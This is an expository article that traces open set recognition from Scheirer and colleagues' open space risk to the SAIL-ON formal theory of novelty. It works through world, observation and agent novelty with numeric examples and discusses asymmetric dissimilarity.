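# From open set recognition to a formal theory of novelty

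## Open set recognition and the risk of labelling what is far from the data

Open set recognition is a form of classification in machine learning in which some inputs at test time may belong to classes absent from the training data. The classifier must assign each input from a known class to that class and label everything else "unknown". The problem comes from computer vision, where Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and two colleagues formalized it in 2013. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers in a US defence program generalized that mathematics into a formal theory of novelty, a set of definitions for when a situation counts as new to any kind of agent, from one that sorts photographs to one that plays Monopoly.

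Most classifiers are built on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the training classes. For example, someone might collect labelled images of ten kinds of animal, turn each image into a feature vector (a list of *d* numbers, treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space), and fit a function that maps every point to one of the ten labels. If every later image also shows one of these ten kinds, the set of classes is closed, and picking the most likely class is a sensible rule. If an image shows an eleventh kind, all ten labels are wrong, but the function can only output one of them.

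*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes classification from recognition, two words that computer vision researchers often use interchangeably. Classification separates the classes in a given set, while recognition picks out a few things from a much larger space of things that nobody has listed. If a biologist wants to recognize a single species of fish, every other object that could appear in the picture is a negative example. Examples of the fish are easy enough to gather, but nobody can gather a fair sample of everything else. Similarly, a face-verification system has one claimed identity to confirm, and all other people are possible impostors.

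*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of class by the information available about them in training. Some classes have labelled examples. Others appear only as negatives, such as background clutter. A few have no examples but do have a description, as when a system has no examples of zebras but has the information that they are striped and horse-shaped. The rest have neither examples nor a description, and these are the unknown classes of open set recognition. Geng and colleagues also warn against confusing the problem with the older "reject option", under which a classifier abstains when its confidence is low. Abstaining makes sense for a smudged digit that might be a 3 or an 8, but the reject option still assumes that one of the known classes is correct.

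### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of how open a problem is. It depends on how many classes appear in training, how many appear in testing, and how many are target classes, which the classifier has to identify.

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

If all three counts are equal, the fraction is 1 and openness is zero. With 10 training classes, 10 target classes and 40 test classes (10 known and 30 new), the fraction is 20/50, its square root is about 0.63, and openness is about 37 percent. With 400 test classes, openness rises to about 78 percent. The square root is used only to slow this increase, since without it moderate numbers of classes would already bring openness close to 1.

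Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give a negative openness. With 3 target, 10 training and 15 test classes, the fraction is 20/18 and openness is slightly below zero. They replaced the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which gives about 11 percent for this case and leaves the first example at 37 percent.

Even in its repaired form, openness counts classes and ignores where they lie in feature space, so adding thirty unfamiliar kinds of beetle to a test on ten familiar kinds gives the same score as adding thirty kinds of lorry. It also describes the test rather than the classifier. An experimenter who holds thirty classes back from training can compute it, but someone who runs a camera in a forest cannot. Scheirer and colleagues expected openness to approach 100 percent for almost any unconstrained problem, and they turned to geometry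 for advice about how a classifier should behave.

### Why half of space ends up labelled "dog"

The support vector machine (SVM) was a standard tool of computer vision at the time. A linear SVM looks for a flat boundary between positive and negative training examples, the set of points where **w**·**x** + *b* = 0, and places it so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side (the margin) is as wide as possible. It labels a new point positive when **w**·**x** + *b* is above zero. The positive region is therefore a half-space, which contains everything on one side of the boundary, out to infinity.

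Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs whose known negatives are frogs and birds. Its boundary separates the dogs from the other animals well. However, it also labels a raccoon far out on the dogs' side as a dog, because nothing limits how far the "dog" region extends on that side. The margin depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary. The score **w**·**x** + *b* grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so a point can have a higher "dog" score than any actual dog just by being further from the frogs. Adding negatives does not reliably help, because one extra training example can tilt the boundary slightly near the data, and that tilt moves the boundary by a very large distance far from the data.

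SVMs are the clearest example of a classifier that labels regions far from its data, but others do it too. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "over-occupied space" for the extra space that closed set classifiers of all sorts assign to their known classes. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng and Pasquali, 2024) points to unbounded regions in random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. Each tree divides the feature space with tests such as "is feature 3 above 7?", so the outermost regions extend without limit in at least one direction.

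### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues base their remedy on where the training samples are, which the designer does know. Far from all of them, there is no good basis for any label. To express this, they drew a large ball *S* around the data and compared volumes inside it. They could not treat every label as equally probable throughout an infinite space, because a constant probability over such a space cannot sum to one.

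Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, made "far" exact. Put a ball of radius *r* around every training sample. Open space, *O*, is whatever part of *S* lies outside all of these small balls. Let *f*(**x**) be 1 where the classifier recognizes a known class and 0 elsewhere. Then

open space risk of *f* = (integral of *f* over *O*) / (integral of *f* over *S*)

which is the share of the labelled region that lies in open space. The word "risk" is slightly misleading, since the ratio contains no probability that an unknown object will actually appear and no cost if one does. Scheirer and colleagues offered it as one possible definition among several. They noted that a version with class frequencies would need further assumptions, because the frequencies of unknown classes are themselves unknown.

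Suppose a class in one dimension has three training samples, at −1, 0 and 1, and *r* is 0.5. The small balls are then intervals that together cover [−1.5, 1.5]. Let *S* be [−10, 10]. An SVM-style classifier that labels everything above −1.5 has a labelled region of length 11.5, of which 8.5 is open space, so its risk is 8.5/11.5, or about 0.74. If *S* is [−R, R], the risk is (R − 1.5)/(R + 1.5), which tends to 1 as R grows. A classifier that labels only [−2, 2] has a labelled region of length 4, of which 1 is open space, so its risk stays at 0.25 as R grows.

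| Labelled region | Risk inside [−10, 10] | Risk inside [−100, 100] | Training samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything above −1.5 | 0.74 | 0.97 | none |
| [−2, 2] | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| [−1.5, 1.5] | 0 | 0 | none |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0 | two of three |

The risk of a half-space increases with the number of dimensions, *d*. Scheirer and colleagues put the training data in a ball, put a larger ball around it, and treated everything between the two as open space. The risk is then about 1 minus the *d*th power of the ratio of the inner radius to the outer radius. If the outer radius is twice the inner one, the risk is already 0.999 in ten dimensions, and image features usually have far more.

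The last row of the table is there because low open space risk is cheap. A classifier that labels almost nothing has it. The quantity Scheirer and colleagues proposed to minimize, the open set risk, therefore adds a second term:

open set risk = open space risk + λ × empirical risk

Empirical risk is the error on the training data, both the positives and the known negatives, and the constant λ sets its weight. With λ at 1 and the fraction of missed samples as the error, the four rows score 0.74, 0.25, 0 and 0.67 inside [−10, 10]. The minimum falls on [−1.5, 1.5], the region the radius marked out. A real trade-off between open space risk and empirical risk arises when the classifier can draw only certain shapes and none of them fits the data exactly.

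Scheirer and colleagues chose a slab. Their "1-vs-set machine" keeps the boundary of an SVM, adds a second boundary parallel to it on the far side of the positive examples, and then shifts both. The penalty grows when the slab is much wider or much narrower than needed to fit the data. The method did better than the ordinary SVMs they compared it with on object recognition and face verification, and it would exclude the raccoon in the example above if the raccoon lies beyond the second plane. However, their theoretical case for it is weaker than it looks. They treat the slab's risk as zero for very large balls because the fraction of a ball that a slab fills tends to zero as the ball grows. This compares the slab with the whole ball, whereas their own definition compares open space with the labelled region. A slab is bounded only in one dimension, where it is an interval. In two dimensions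 it is an infinitely long strip, so the share of it that lies far from the data still tends to 1 as the ball grows.

### Scores that decay with distance

Closing off the labelled region on every side bounds the ratio. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) does this by changing the score. In its "compact abating probability" model, the score is the probability that a point belongs to a class, and it falls as the point moves from the known data toward open space. The classifier accepts a label only when this score exceeds a threshold.

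The three samples at −1, 0 and 1 show why this works. Let the score of a point be e^(−*t*), where *t* is its distance to the nearest sample. A threshold of about 0.61 accepts points up to 0.5 away, so the labelled region is [−1.5, 1.5] and the open space risk is zero. Lowering the threshold to about 0.37 expands the region to [−2, 2], which has the risk of 0.25 from before. At 0.1 the region extends 2.3 units beyond the outer samples and the risk is about 0.55. No positive threshold brings back the infinite half-line, because the score approaches zero with distance and so falls below any positive threshold at some finite distance. Raising the threshold far enough shrinks the labelled region until it lies inside the small balls, where the risk is zero.

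Bendale and Boult proved a more general version, which covers the sum of any finite number of such decaying models with non-negative weights. Each model has a threshold that confines it to a bounded region with no open space risk. The thresholded sum is positive only inside the union of those regions, so the combined risk can be made as small as one likes. A second theorem extends the result to linearly transformed features. A system that recognizes only near-copies of its training images would satisfy the theorem, and Bendale and Boult acknowledged that the classifier may hardly generalize at all at the threshold that brings the risk to zero.

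The decay matters as much as the threshold. Many classifiers output a probability, but thresholding it does not have the same effect unless it decays with distance from the data. One family of classifiers measures the distance from an input to the mean of each known class and converts the distances to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one over the known classes. Take two classes with means at −1 and 1, and let each score be minus half the squared distance. An input at 1, the mean of the second class, gets a probability of 0.88 for that class. An input at 10, far from both classes, gets a probability within about two parts in a billion of 1 for the same class. Both exponentials are tiny at that distance, but the scaling keeps only their ratio. Bendale and Boult attribute the fault to the scaling's assumption that one of the known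 classes must be the right one. When unknown classes exist, the probabilities of the known classes need not sum to one.

### Open world recognition

A system that can reject is still not a system that can learn. If raccoons keep coming, the classifier so far will return "unknown" for the thousandth as it did for the first. Bendale and Boult therefore defined a larger problem, open world recognition, whose solution is a tuple [F, φ, ν, L, I] with these parts:

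- F is the recognition function. It returns a positive whole number for a known class and 0 for "unknown". It relies on φ, a list of scoring functions, one per known class, each of which must keep its own open space risk under control.
- ν is the novelty detector. It reads the list of scores and outputs 0 when they indicate an unknown class. The simplest version checks whether the highest score passes a threshold.
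- L is the labelling process, which takes the inputs set aside as unknown and gives them class labels.
- I is the incremental learner, which adds a scoring function to φ for each new class.

Suppose the known classes are dog, frog and bird, with labels 1 to 3, and the threshold is 0.5. An image of a raccoon scores 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The highest score is below the threshold, so ν outputs 0 and F returns 0. Once enough such images have accumulated, a person examines them and finds two new kinds of animal, raccoons and owls. These become classes 4 and 5, the learner adds two scoring functions, and the next raccoon is labelled 4. Bendale and Boult would have preferred to automate every step but assumed human labels for the time being. Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, stores a mean for each class and scores inputs by a decaying function of distance, so adding a class does not require retraining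 the whole system. They tested it on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million images.

### What the formalism leaves out

These definitions are limited because they refer only to the feature space. If the world changes but the camera does not register it, the feature vector stays the same, and no change has occurred under the definitions. A cracked lens, however, can move an ordinary dog's feature vector into open space, which does count as a change. The definitions cannot separate changes in the world from faults in the camera because they do not represent the world apart from its features.

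Open set recognition also leaves out actions. A classifier's label doesn't affect the next image, whereas a chess program's move affects the next position. If captured pieces started to re-enter the game after a delay, the program's plans would no longer work, even though no new class of piece had appeared and each single position might look familiar. Open set recognition leaves out the task as well. A flap that opens only for dogs and an app that sorts holiday photographs could have exactly the same open space risk, though a mistake by the flap lets a raccoon into the kitchen and a mistake by the app spoils an album.

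The risk also depends on the radius *r*. In the one-dimensional example, the region [−2, 2] had a risk of 0.25 because *r* was 0.5. If *r* is 1, the small balls cover [−2, 2] exactly, and the same classifier on the same data has a risk of zero. The theorems hold for either value, and the formalism provides no basis for choosing between them.

By then, researchers in open set recognition had doubts of their own. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) reviewed a decade of algorithms, many with proven bounds on the risk from unknown classes, and judged current techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. In March of the same year, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made a broader criticism in a call for research proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019). DARPA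 accepted that open set techniques could handle well-defined tasks, such as noticing letters among images of digits, but said they did not apply to "changes in environment, task, context, or goals" while a system was running. It used "novelty" for any situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. It wanted the program to end with an accepted theory of novelty, including measures of how hard a given novelty is for an AI system.

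DARPA's SAIL-ON program ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists the program's three aims: to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, to build AI systems that act well in open worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains. DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, and kept a firewall between the two groups. In earlier research, the people who built an agent had often also designed the novelties it was tested on, so those novelties were not very surprising. The test domains included Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly, CartPole (a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright), and the recognition of images and human activities.

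A Novelty Working Group with members from across the program was responsible for the theory. Boult and Scheirer (2024) edited a book of its results, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, in which different members develop theories for CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) had presented the framework in an earlier paper, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. The framework models the world that gives rise to the features, with a function that maps the state of that world to what the agent observes. It also adds actions, a task and a measure of how much worse the agent did than it could have done. An open set classifier fits this framework as an agent whose only action is to report its label.

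## Novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent

A classifier that receives only feature vectors cannot tell a strange animal from a cracked lens. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) opens with three questions about such cases. Is a change novel if anyone can notice it but it doesn't affect how well the agent does? What if the change does harm but the agent cannot perceive it? And what if the world stays the same, but a random sensor error puts the agent in a state it has never been in? Decades of work on anomaly detection, out-of-distribution detection and open set recognition had produced no consistent definition that would settle these cases. The framework gives three definitions, one for the world, one for what the agent observes and one for the agent's own verdict, and a case can be novel under one but not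 another.

### The parts of a theory

The worked example is CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which the agent can only push the cart left or right. The world state, *w*, is a list of numbers describing everything in the environment that matters to the task, including what the agent cannot sense. CartPole's world state has sixteen numbers: the strength of gravity (normally 9.8), the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and its mass per unit length, the force of a push (10), any sideways force on the cart (0), four limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle, the time step, the start time, and the current position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. The world space is the set of all allowed states. An evaluator may restrict it to the region of space and time that the agent samples, or to a finite list of items.

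The perceptual operator, *P*, turns the world state into the observation, *x* = *P*(*w*). In CartPole it passes on the four numbers that describe the current motion and drops the other twelve. The agent therefore never observes gravity, though it might infer its strength from how quickly the pole tips over. *P* includes the sensors and any processing of their data outside the agent. If the sensors reach only part of the world, two states that differ only outside that part produce the same observation. The observation cannot contain more numbers than the world state, so if the sensor is a camera, the world state must be at least as detailed as the image.

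The agent has an internal state, *s*. Its state recognition function, *f*, takes the observation and the current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action:

*f*(*x*, *s*) = (*s*′, *a*)

For the simple CartPole agent that Boult and colleagues tested, *s* holds the physical constants the agent assumes, and *a* is "left" or "right". For a classifier, *a* is the label it reports. The function *f* can change, since a learning agent may come to treat the same observation differently. A transition function, *T*, takes the world state and the action and returns the next world state, possibly with some randomness. The framework does not depend on *T* being correct. The world may change in ways nobody anticipated, and the next state then differs from the one *T* returns.

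So far this would describe almost any agent. To define novelty, the framework adds a set *N* of the internal states in which the agent has concluded that the world is novel. *N* can be empty, as it is for an ordinary closed set classifier. The framework also adds the experience, *E*, a record of every world state so far. An oracle, an evaluator with access to the true world states, keeps this record, and the agent may remember none of it. In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues had imagined a more limited oracle that marks the parts of feature space where no known class exists. They pointed out that these marks alone would make a weak recognition system, even without training samples.

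The theory has two dissimilarity functions, D_world and D_obs. Each takes two world states and returns a non-negative number, but D_obs applies *P* to both states before comparing them. Each has a threshold, δ_world or δ_obs, and a dissimilarity above it counts as novelty. A full theory also contains regret functions, which measure how much worse the agent did than it could have.

### Any number of theories

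Every full choice of these parts is a separate theory of novelty, and any task can have infinitely many. Suppose gravity in CartPole rises from 9.8 to 10, and two evaluators both use the difference in gravity as D_world. If one sets δ_world to 0.1 and the other to 0.5, the change is a world novelty only for the first. Neither is mistaken, because they are using different theories. The book that Boult and Scheirer edited has two chapters on CartPole, one for the usual flat version and one for a three-dimensional version.

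The framework therefore cannot class anything as novel until someone chooses its functions and thresholds. A poor choice of D_world will give poor results, however exact the definitions are. If two evaluators disagree over whether a change is novel, they can use the framework to look for the function or threshold they chose differently.

Boult and colleagues call their theories implicit, by analogy with geometry. The equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0 defines a circle by providing a test for whether a point lies on it, but it contains no instructions for drawing one. Similarly, an implicit theory of novelty contains functions for checking whether a state is novel but no procedure for producing novel states. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory built on such a procedure must be incomplete, because a fixed set of worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them form a closed world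 by definition. Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, instead set out to formalize the interventions that produce novelty. An evaluator with only an implicit theory can judge whether a test case is novel but needs a separate source of test cases.

### Three definitions

Let *v* be the present world state and *E* the record of all earlier states. The present observation is *P*(*v*), and *s* is the agent's internal state just before the observation arrives.

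- World novelty: the smallest D_world(*u*, *v*), over all *u* in *E*, is greater than δ_world.
- Observation novelty: the smallest D_obs(*u*, *v*), over all *u* in *E*, is greater than δ_obs.
- Agent novelty: *f*(*P*(*v*), *s*) = (*s*′, *a*), and *s*′ is in *N*.

The first two conditions require the present state to differ enough from every state in the record. If the threshold is 1 and the record holds three states, at dissimilarities of 5, 9 and 0.2 from the present one, the present state is not novel because it is too similar to the third. The order of *u* and *v* can matter because a dissimilarity function need not be symmetric.

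The record must start with some content, since an empty record has no smallest value. For a classifier this would be the training data, and for a CartPole agent a run of ordinary episodes. The record then grows, so something novel becomes less novel when it recurs. The first raccoon at a dog flap may be a world novelty, but the second matches the first, which is now in the record.

A change in how often familiar things appear can also be a world novelty. If the world state includes probabilities, such as the probability that a visitor at the flap is a cat, a large enough change in that probability is a world novelty even if every visitor belongs to a familiar kind.

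Only the oracle can establish that a state is a world novelty, because nobody else has *E* and D_world. An agent that had D_obs could build its own detector for observation novelty. In practice, as Boult and colleagues note, an agent has to learn an approximation from data or follow preprogrammed rules, and it rarely stores all its inputs. It can therefore disagree with the oracle even about whether its own observations are novel, which is why agent novelty has a separate definition.

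### Repairing the agent's condition

The condition for agent novelty in the list above corrects the one published by Boult and colleagues, which is *f*(*x*) = *N*, apart from a time index. The published condition cannot be right as written, because *f* needs two inputs, the observation and the internal state, and the equation gives it only one. The function also returns a pair, an internal state and an action, which cannot equal *N*, a set of internal states. The correction comes from an earlier passage of the same paper, in which the agent identifies the world as novel if its internal state is a member of *N*.

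Under the published condition, agent novelty depends only on the observation. The repair makes it also depend on the agent's history, so the same image can be an agent novelty at one moment and not at the next. Many sensible detectors work this way, reporting nothing until they have received several odd observations, since a single one could easily be noise.

The published verbal explanation also covers an observation that the agent "cannot map" to any of its internal states. A function returns an output for every input, so this case needs its own output. The simplest solution is to add a failure state and include it in *N*. This is lenient, because software that crashes on a strange image would then count as having detected the novelty. A confident mistake, such as mapping a raccoon to the state for "dog", does not count as agent novelty.

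The preprint by Boult and colleagues contains a similar slip involving time. It compares the present state with a record that includes that state. A state's dissimilarity to itself is zero under any ordinary measure, so nothing could ever be novel. In the conference paper, the record stops one step before the present.

In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) criticized the original framework for using an imprecise model, ignoring uncertainty, and introducing thresholds without any meaningful discussion of how to set them. Terrance Boult is the lead author of both papers. They added a third dissimilarity function, which belongs to the agent and can use the observations and the history of the agent's internal states. The agent declares novelty when this dissimilarity exceeds a separate threshold. This fits the repaired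 condition if *N* is the set of internal states in which the value is too high. A program can compute this version of *N*, which the original framework left entirely open.

Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, reduce all three spaces to one pattern. Each consists of a space of states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past states. These determine a known set, and any state outside it is novel. For world novelty, the known set contains every state within δ_world of something in the record. For agent novelty, it contains every internal state that is not in *N*. The number of spaces need not be three. The simplest case has two, a world and an agent that observes it perfectly, and an evaluator can add others as needed.

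### Open set recognition as a special case

Boult and colleagues name open set recognition among the models their definitions should cover, but they do not derive it. The short derivation here is original.

Open set recognition has no world behind the features, so let the world state be the feature vector itself and let *P* leave it unchanged. Let the record contain the training samples of one known class. Let D_obs be the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two feature vectors, and let δ_obs be *r*, the radius of the small balls around the training samples. An input is then an observation novelty if its distance to the nearest training sample is greater than *r*. These are the points outside all the small balls, and those of them that lie within the large ball *S* make up the open space, *O*, of Bendale and Boult. Even the boundary agrees. Their small balls are closed, so a point at a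 distance of exactly *r* is not in open space, and it is not an observation novelty either. (*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) credits this definition of open space to the compact abating probability model.)

The agent comes next. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier assigns the known class and 0 where it returns "unknown", and let "unknown" be the only internal state in *N*. Where *g* is 1, the agent has flagged nothing. The labelled part of open space therefore consists of observation novelties that the agent fails to flag, which the framework calls ignored novelty. Feng and colleagues, in their paper on random forests, call this region "known labeled open space". The integral of *g* over a region is the volume of its labelled part, so

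open space risk = volume of ignored novelty / volume of the labelled region

In the earlier example with training samples at −1, 0 and 1, the classifier that labels [−2, 2] has a risk of 0.25 because it ignores the novelty in the outermost half unit on each side.

The other term of the open set risk corresponds to faux novelty, the framework's name for a false alarm. For example, a classifier that labels only [−0.5, 0.5] returns "unknown" for the training samples at −1 and 1, although both are in the record. In the one-class example, a designer who minimizes the open set risk therefore trades ignored novelty against faux novelty, and the constant λ sets their relative weight.

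Bendale and Boult draw their balls around positive samples only, so the frogs in a dog classifier's training data can lie in the open space of the class "dog". Under the framework, however, a frog that the agent has already encountered is not novel. The derivation is therefore exact only if the record leaves out such known negatives.

The special case also shows the benefit of representing the world separately from observations. Suppose a raccoon's features fall close to those of a dog in the training data. The point lies inside a small ball around a training point, so it contributes nothing to open space risk. If the world state includes the species, however, the raccoon can be a world novelty even though the observation is familiar. An evaluator can describe this failure in the framework but not in the terms of open set recognition.

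The description of the failure depends on where the perceptual operator ends and the agent begins. If the program that turns images into features belongs to *P*, the raccoon was imperceptible and the agent could not have detected it. If the program belongs to the agent, the observation is the image itself, which may look quite unlike any earlier image, and the agent has ignored an observation novelty. The framework places all processing in *P* outside the agent but does not specify which processing belongs to *P*, so the same raccoon and software fit either description.

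*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) treats the label predicted by the perceptual operators as the agent's state, which makes two of the three types of novelty, agent novelty and observation novelty, equivalent. This is a legitimate theory, but it rules out any case in which the observation is novel and the agent fails to flag it, so every missed novelty counts as a failure of perception.

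### The eight combinations

The three types are generally independent, so there are eight combinations. The examples in the table use a camera at the dog flap and a classifier whose known classes are dogs, frogs and birds.

| World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | unanimous | first raccoon, unfamiliar features, label "unknown" |
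| yes | yes | no | ignored | first raccoon, unfamiliar features, label "dog" |
| yes | no | yes | imperceptible | first raccoon, a dog's features, label "unknown" |
| yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored | first raccoon, a dog's features, label "dog" |
| no | yes | yes | faux | familiar dog, corrupted image, label "unknown" |
| no | yes | no | faux and ignored | familiar dog, corrupted image, label "dog" |
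| no | no | yes | faux | familiar dog, clear image, label "unknown" |
| no | no | no | no novelty | familiar dog, clear image, label "dog" |

A novelty is imperceptible if the world is novel but the observation is not. It is faux if the world is not novel but the observation is, or the agent judges that there is novelty. It is ignored if the world or the observation is novel but the agent flags nothing. The published table also divides each row by whether regret in the world and regret in the observation are high or low. This gives 32 cells and further names, such as managed novelty and nuisance novelty.

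An agent's performance can't be judged from these names alone. A classifier that labels a corrupted image of a familiar dog as "dog" has done its job, even though it ignored a novelty. Boult and colleagues make the same point about agents that never adapt, which may ignore every novelty and still perform well. "Faux" covers problems with different remedies. If the agent answered "unknown" to a corrupted image, the answer was reasonable and someone should check the camera. If the image was clear, the agent is at fault.

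They predict that novelty will be harder to handle where the world and the observation differ. This can happen when the observation leaves out a variable, or when an image has several possible labels and the evaluator uses only one. They expect particular difficulty when that label belongs to a small part of the image. For example, in a photograph of a familiar dog with an unfamiliar beetle on its collar, the evaluator may use only the label for the beetle, while the image as a whole resembles earlier pictures of the dog.

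A classifier that never learns doesn't fit the table well. It labels the thousandth raccoon "unknown", which is still correct because it has no class for raccoons. But the record already contains 999 raccoons, so the world and the observation are no longer novel, and the correct answer falls under the last of the faux rows. An evaluator could avoid this by freezing the record at the end of training. The paper offers some support for this when it describes novelty as dissimilarity to the experience of "some non-novel worlds", but its formal definition of the record includes every state the agent has met.

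### Four hard cases

Suppose the CartPole world contains a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never touch the first pair, and suppose the second pole becomes longer. Boult and colleagues compute D_obs for CartPole by starting two worlds from the same observed state, applying the same push and comparing what the agent would observe next. The longer pole doesn't change those observations, so D_obs is zero. D_world is above zero because it also covers what the agent cannot observe. Boult and colleagues class the change as an imperceptible novelty, and an agent that does nothing about it has also ignored it.

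It is less clear whether a pole that touches nothing should count as a novelty. In the preprint, two states may have zero dissimilarity if they are identical "in terms of the task". The second pole has no bearing on the task, so an evaluator could set D_world to zero and find no novelty. The conference paper replaces "the task" with "the task and hidden variables", and the hidden variables differ here, so its wording doesn't support a zero. An evaluator can still disregard the second pole by leaving it out of the world space, which only has to contain what is relevant.

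Something hidden can still be perceptible through its effects. If an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it, the agent can observe the pole jerking without a push. The worlds with and without the pendulum then lead to different next observations, so D_obs is above zero.

The transmission glitch is also an example from the paper. A camera sends an image of a static scene that it has sent before, but transmission errors corrupt the image. This is presumably meant to be faux novelty, since the scene is familiar and only the observation is strange. Reaching that classification takes care because *P* is a function. If *w* describes only the scene, the same *w* always produces the same image, and a glitch is impossible.

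The two versions of the paper solve this differently. In the preprint, *P* can change over time. In the conference paper, *P* stays the same and its settings are part of *w*, so the condition of the line belongs to the state of the world. The conference version works better formally because D_obs takes two world states as inputs. If the scene is the same and the glitch is not part of *w*, D_obs receives the same state twice and can only return its usual value for identical states. Including the settings in *w* fixes this but creates a smaller problem, because the glitch is now a difference between two world states and counts as faux only if D_world disregards the condition of the line.

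The same choice arises when a camera is replaced, and it matters more because the change is permanent. Suppose the new camera renders colours differently, so its first images are observation novelties. If *w* describes only the scene, the new camera is a faux novelty, in the same rows of the table as the glitch. But an agent should adapt to a new camera and wait for a glitch to pass. If *w* also includes the camera settings, an evaluator can separate the two cases by having D_world count the type of camera and ignore momentary errors. The new camera is then a world novelty, and a unanimous one if the agent flags it. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* likewise treats sensor changes as world novelty, along with new backgrounds and new document materials.

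Either way, images from the new camera stop being novel only one scene at a time. After a picture of the garden from the new camera enters the record, a picture of the kitchen from the same camera may still resemble neither that picture nor the old camera's pictures of the kitchen. The definitions compare whole states one at a time, so the record can contain the new colours and the kitchen separately and still have no close match for the two together.

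The last case is an agent that flags a novelty it could not have sensed. The table has a row for this, although Boult and colleagues remark that an agent "cannot directly react" to an imperceptible novelty. An agent can end up in this row by luck, if it raises a false alarm just as the hidden pole grows longer. It can also get there by skill if D_obs compares single observations while the agent tracks sequences, because a series of familiar observations can be very unusual as a series. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues describe another way. Their agent judges its observations against a statistical model of limited data, so it may flag something that does not count as novel when the evaluator compares it with a large set of actual states.

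If the agent succeeded by tracking sequences, the framework allows an evaluator to redefine D_obs to cover consecutive states, and the world, observation and agent criteria may then agree. But the definitions do not distinguish this success from an alarm that was correct by luck. Agent novelty requires only that the agent's internal state is in *N*, whether or not the change in the world put it there.

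This also affects unanimous novelty, which the paper describes as "correctly detected by the agent". Suppose the first raccoon arrives at the flap just as a line error corrupts the image, and the agent returns "unknown" because of the corruption. The world, the observation and the agent's verdict all count as novel, so the agent gets credit for detecting a raccoon that did not affect its answer. In a simulator, an evaluator could rerun the episode without the raccoon to see whether the answer changes, but the definitions do not require this.

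## Dissimilarity and the choice of what counts as different

Boult and Scheirer require little of a dissimilarity function beyond a non-negative result. It can be an ordinary distance, a statistical measure, or a measure that also draws on a hierarchy of categories. They avoid the word "distance" because human judgements of likeness do not behave like distances, a point they take partly from the psychologist Amos Tversky.

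### Why a distance asks too much

A metric, the mathematical term for a distance function, obeys three axioms:

- Minimality: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, and no distance is below zero.
- Symmetry: the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*.
- Triangle inequality: the distance from *a* to *c* is at most the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*.

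Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality describe how people judge likeness. Against minimality, he noted that people in some recognition experiments identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. Against the triangle inequality, he gave the example that Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba resembles Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

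Tversky's main evidence concerns symmetry. He asked 69 students which order they preferred when comparing pairs of countries. For one pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. This could be a habit of speech, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 such pairs, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first. The effect also appeared in a task without ratings, in which people saw two block letters very briefly and said whether they were the same. They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1 percent of trials when the standard letter included all the lines of the other (as E includes F), and in 12.4 percent in the reverse case. Tversky still thought symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many others.

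To explain the asymmetry, he represented things as sets of features:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only *a* has) − β × (features only *b* has)

Each bracket stands for the combined prominence of those features, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, features that only *a* has reduce the similarity more than features that only *b* has, so swapping *a* and *b* can change the result.

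An evaluator of novelty may want this asymmetry. Suppose the dissimilarity of a new state to an old one is the number of features only the new state has, plus 0.2 times the number only the old state has, and the threshold for novelty is 1. If the record holds a dog in full view and the next dog is half hidden behind a bush, with three features out of sight, the second dog's dissimilarity is 0.6 and it is not novel. If the half-hidden dog comes first, the dog in full view has three features that the record lacks, so its dissimilarity is 3 and it is novel. A metric is symmetric, so it would assign the same value in both cases.

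The framework loses little without the axioms. Its definitions never add dissimilarities, so they do not need the triangle inequality. They do need a weak form of minimality, which the published requirements omit. Without it, the dissimilarity of a state to itself could exceed the threshold, and an exact repetition of a past state could count as novel.

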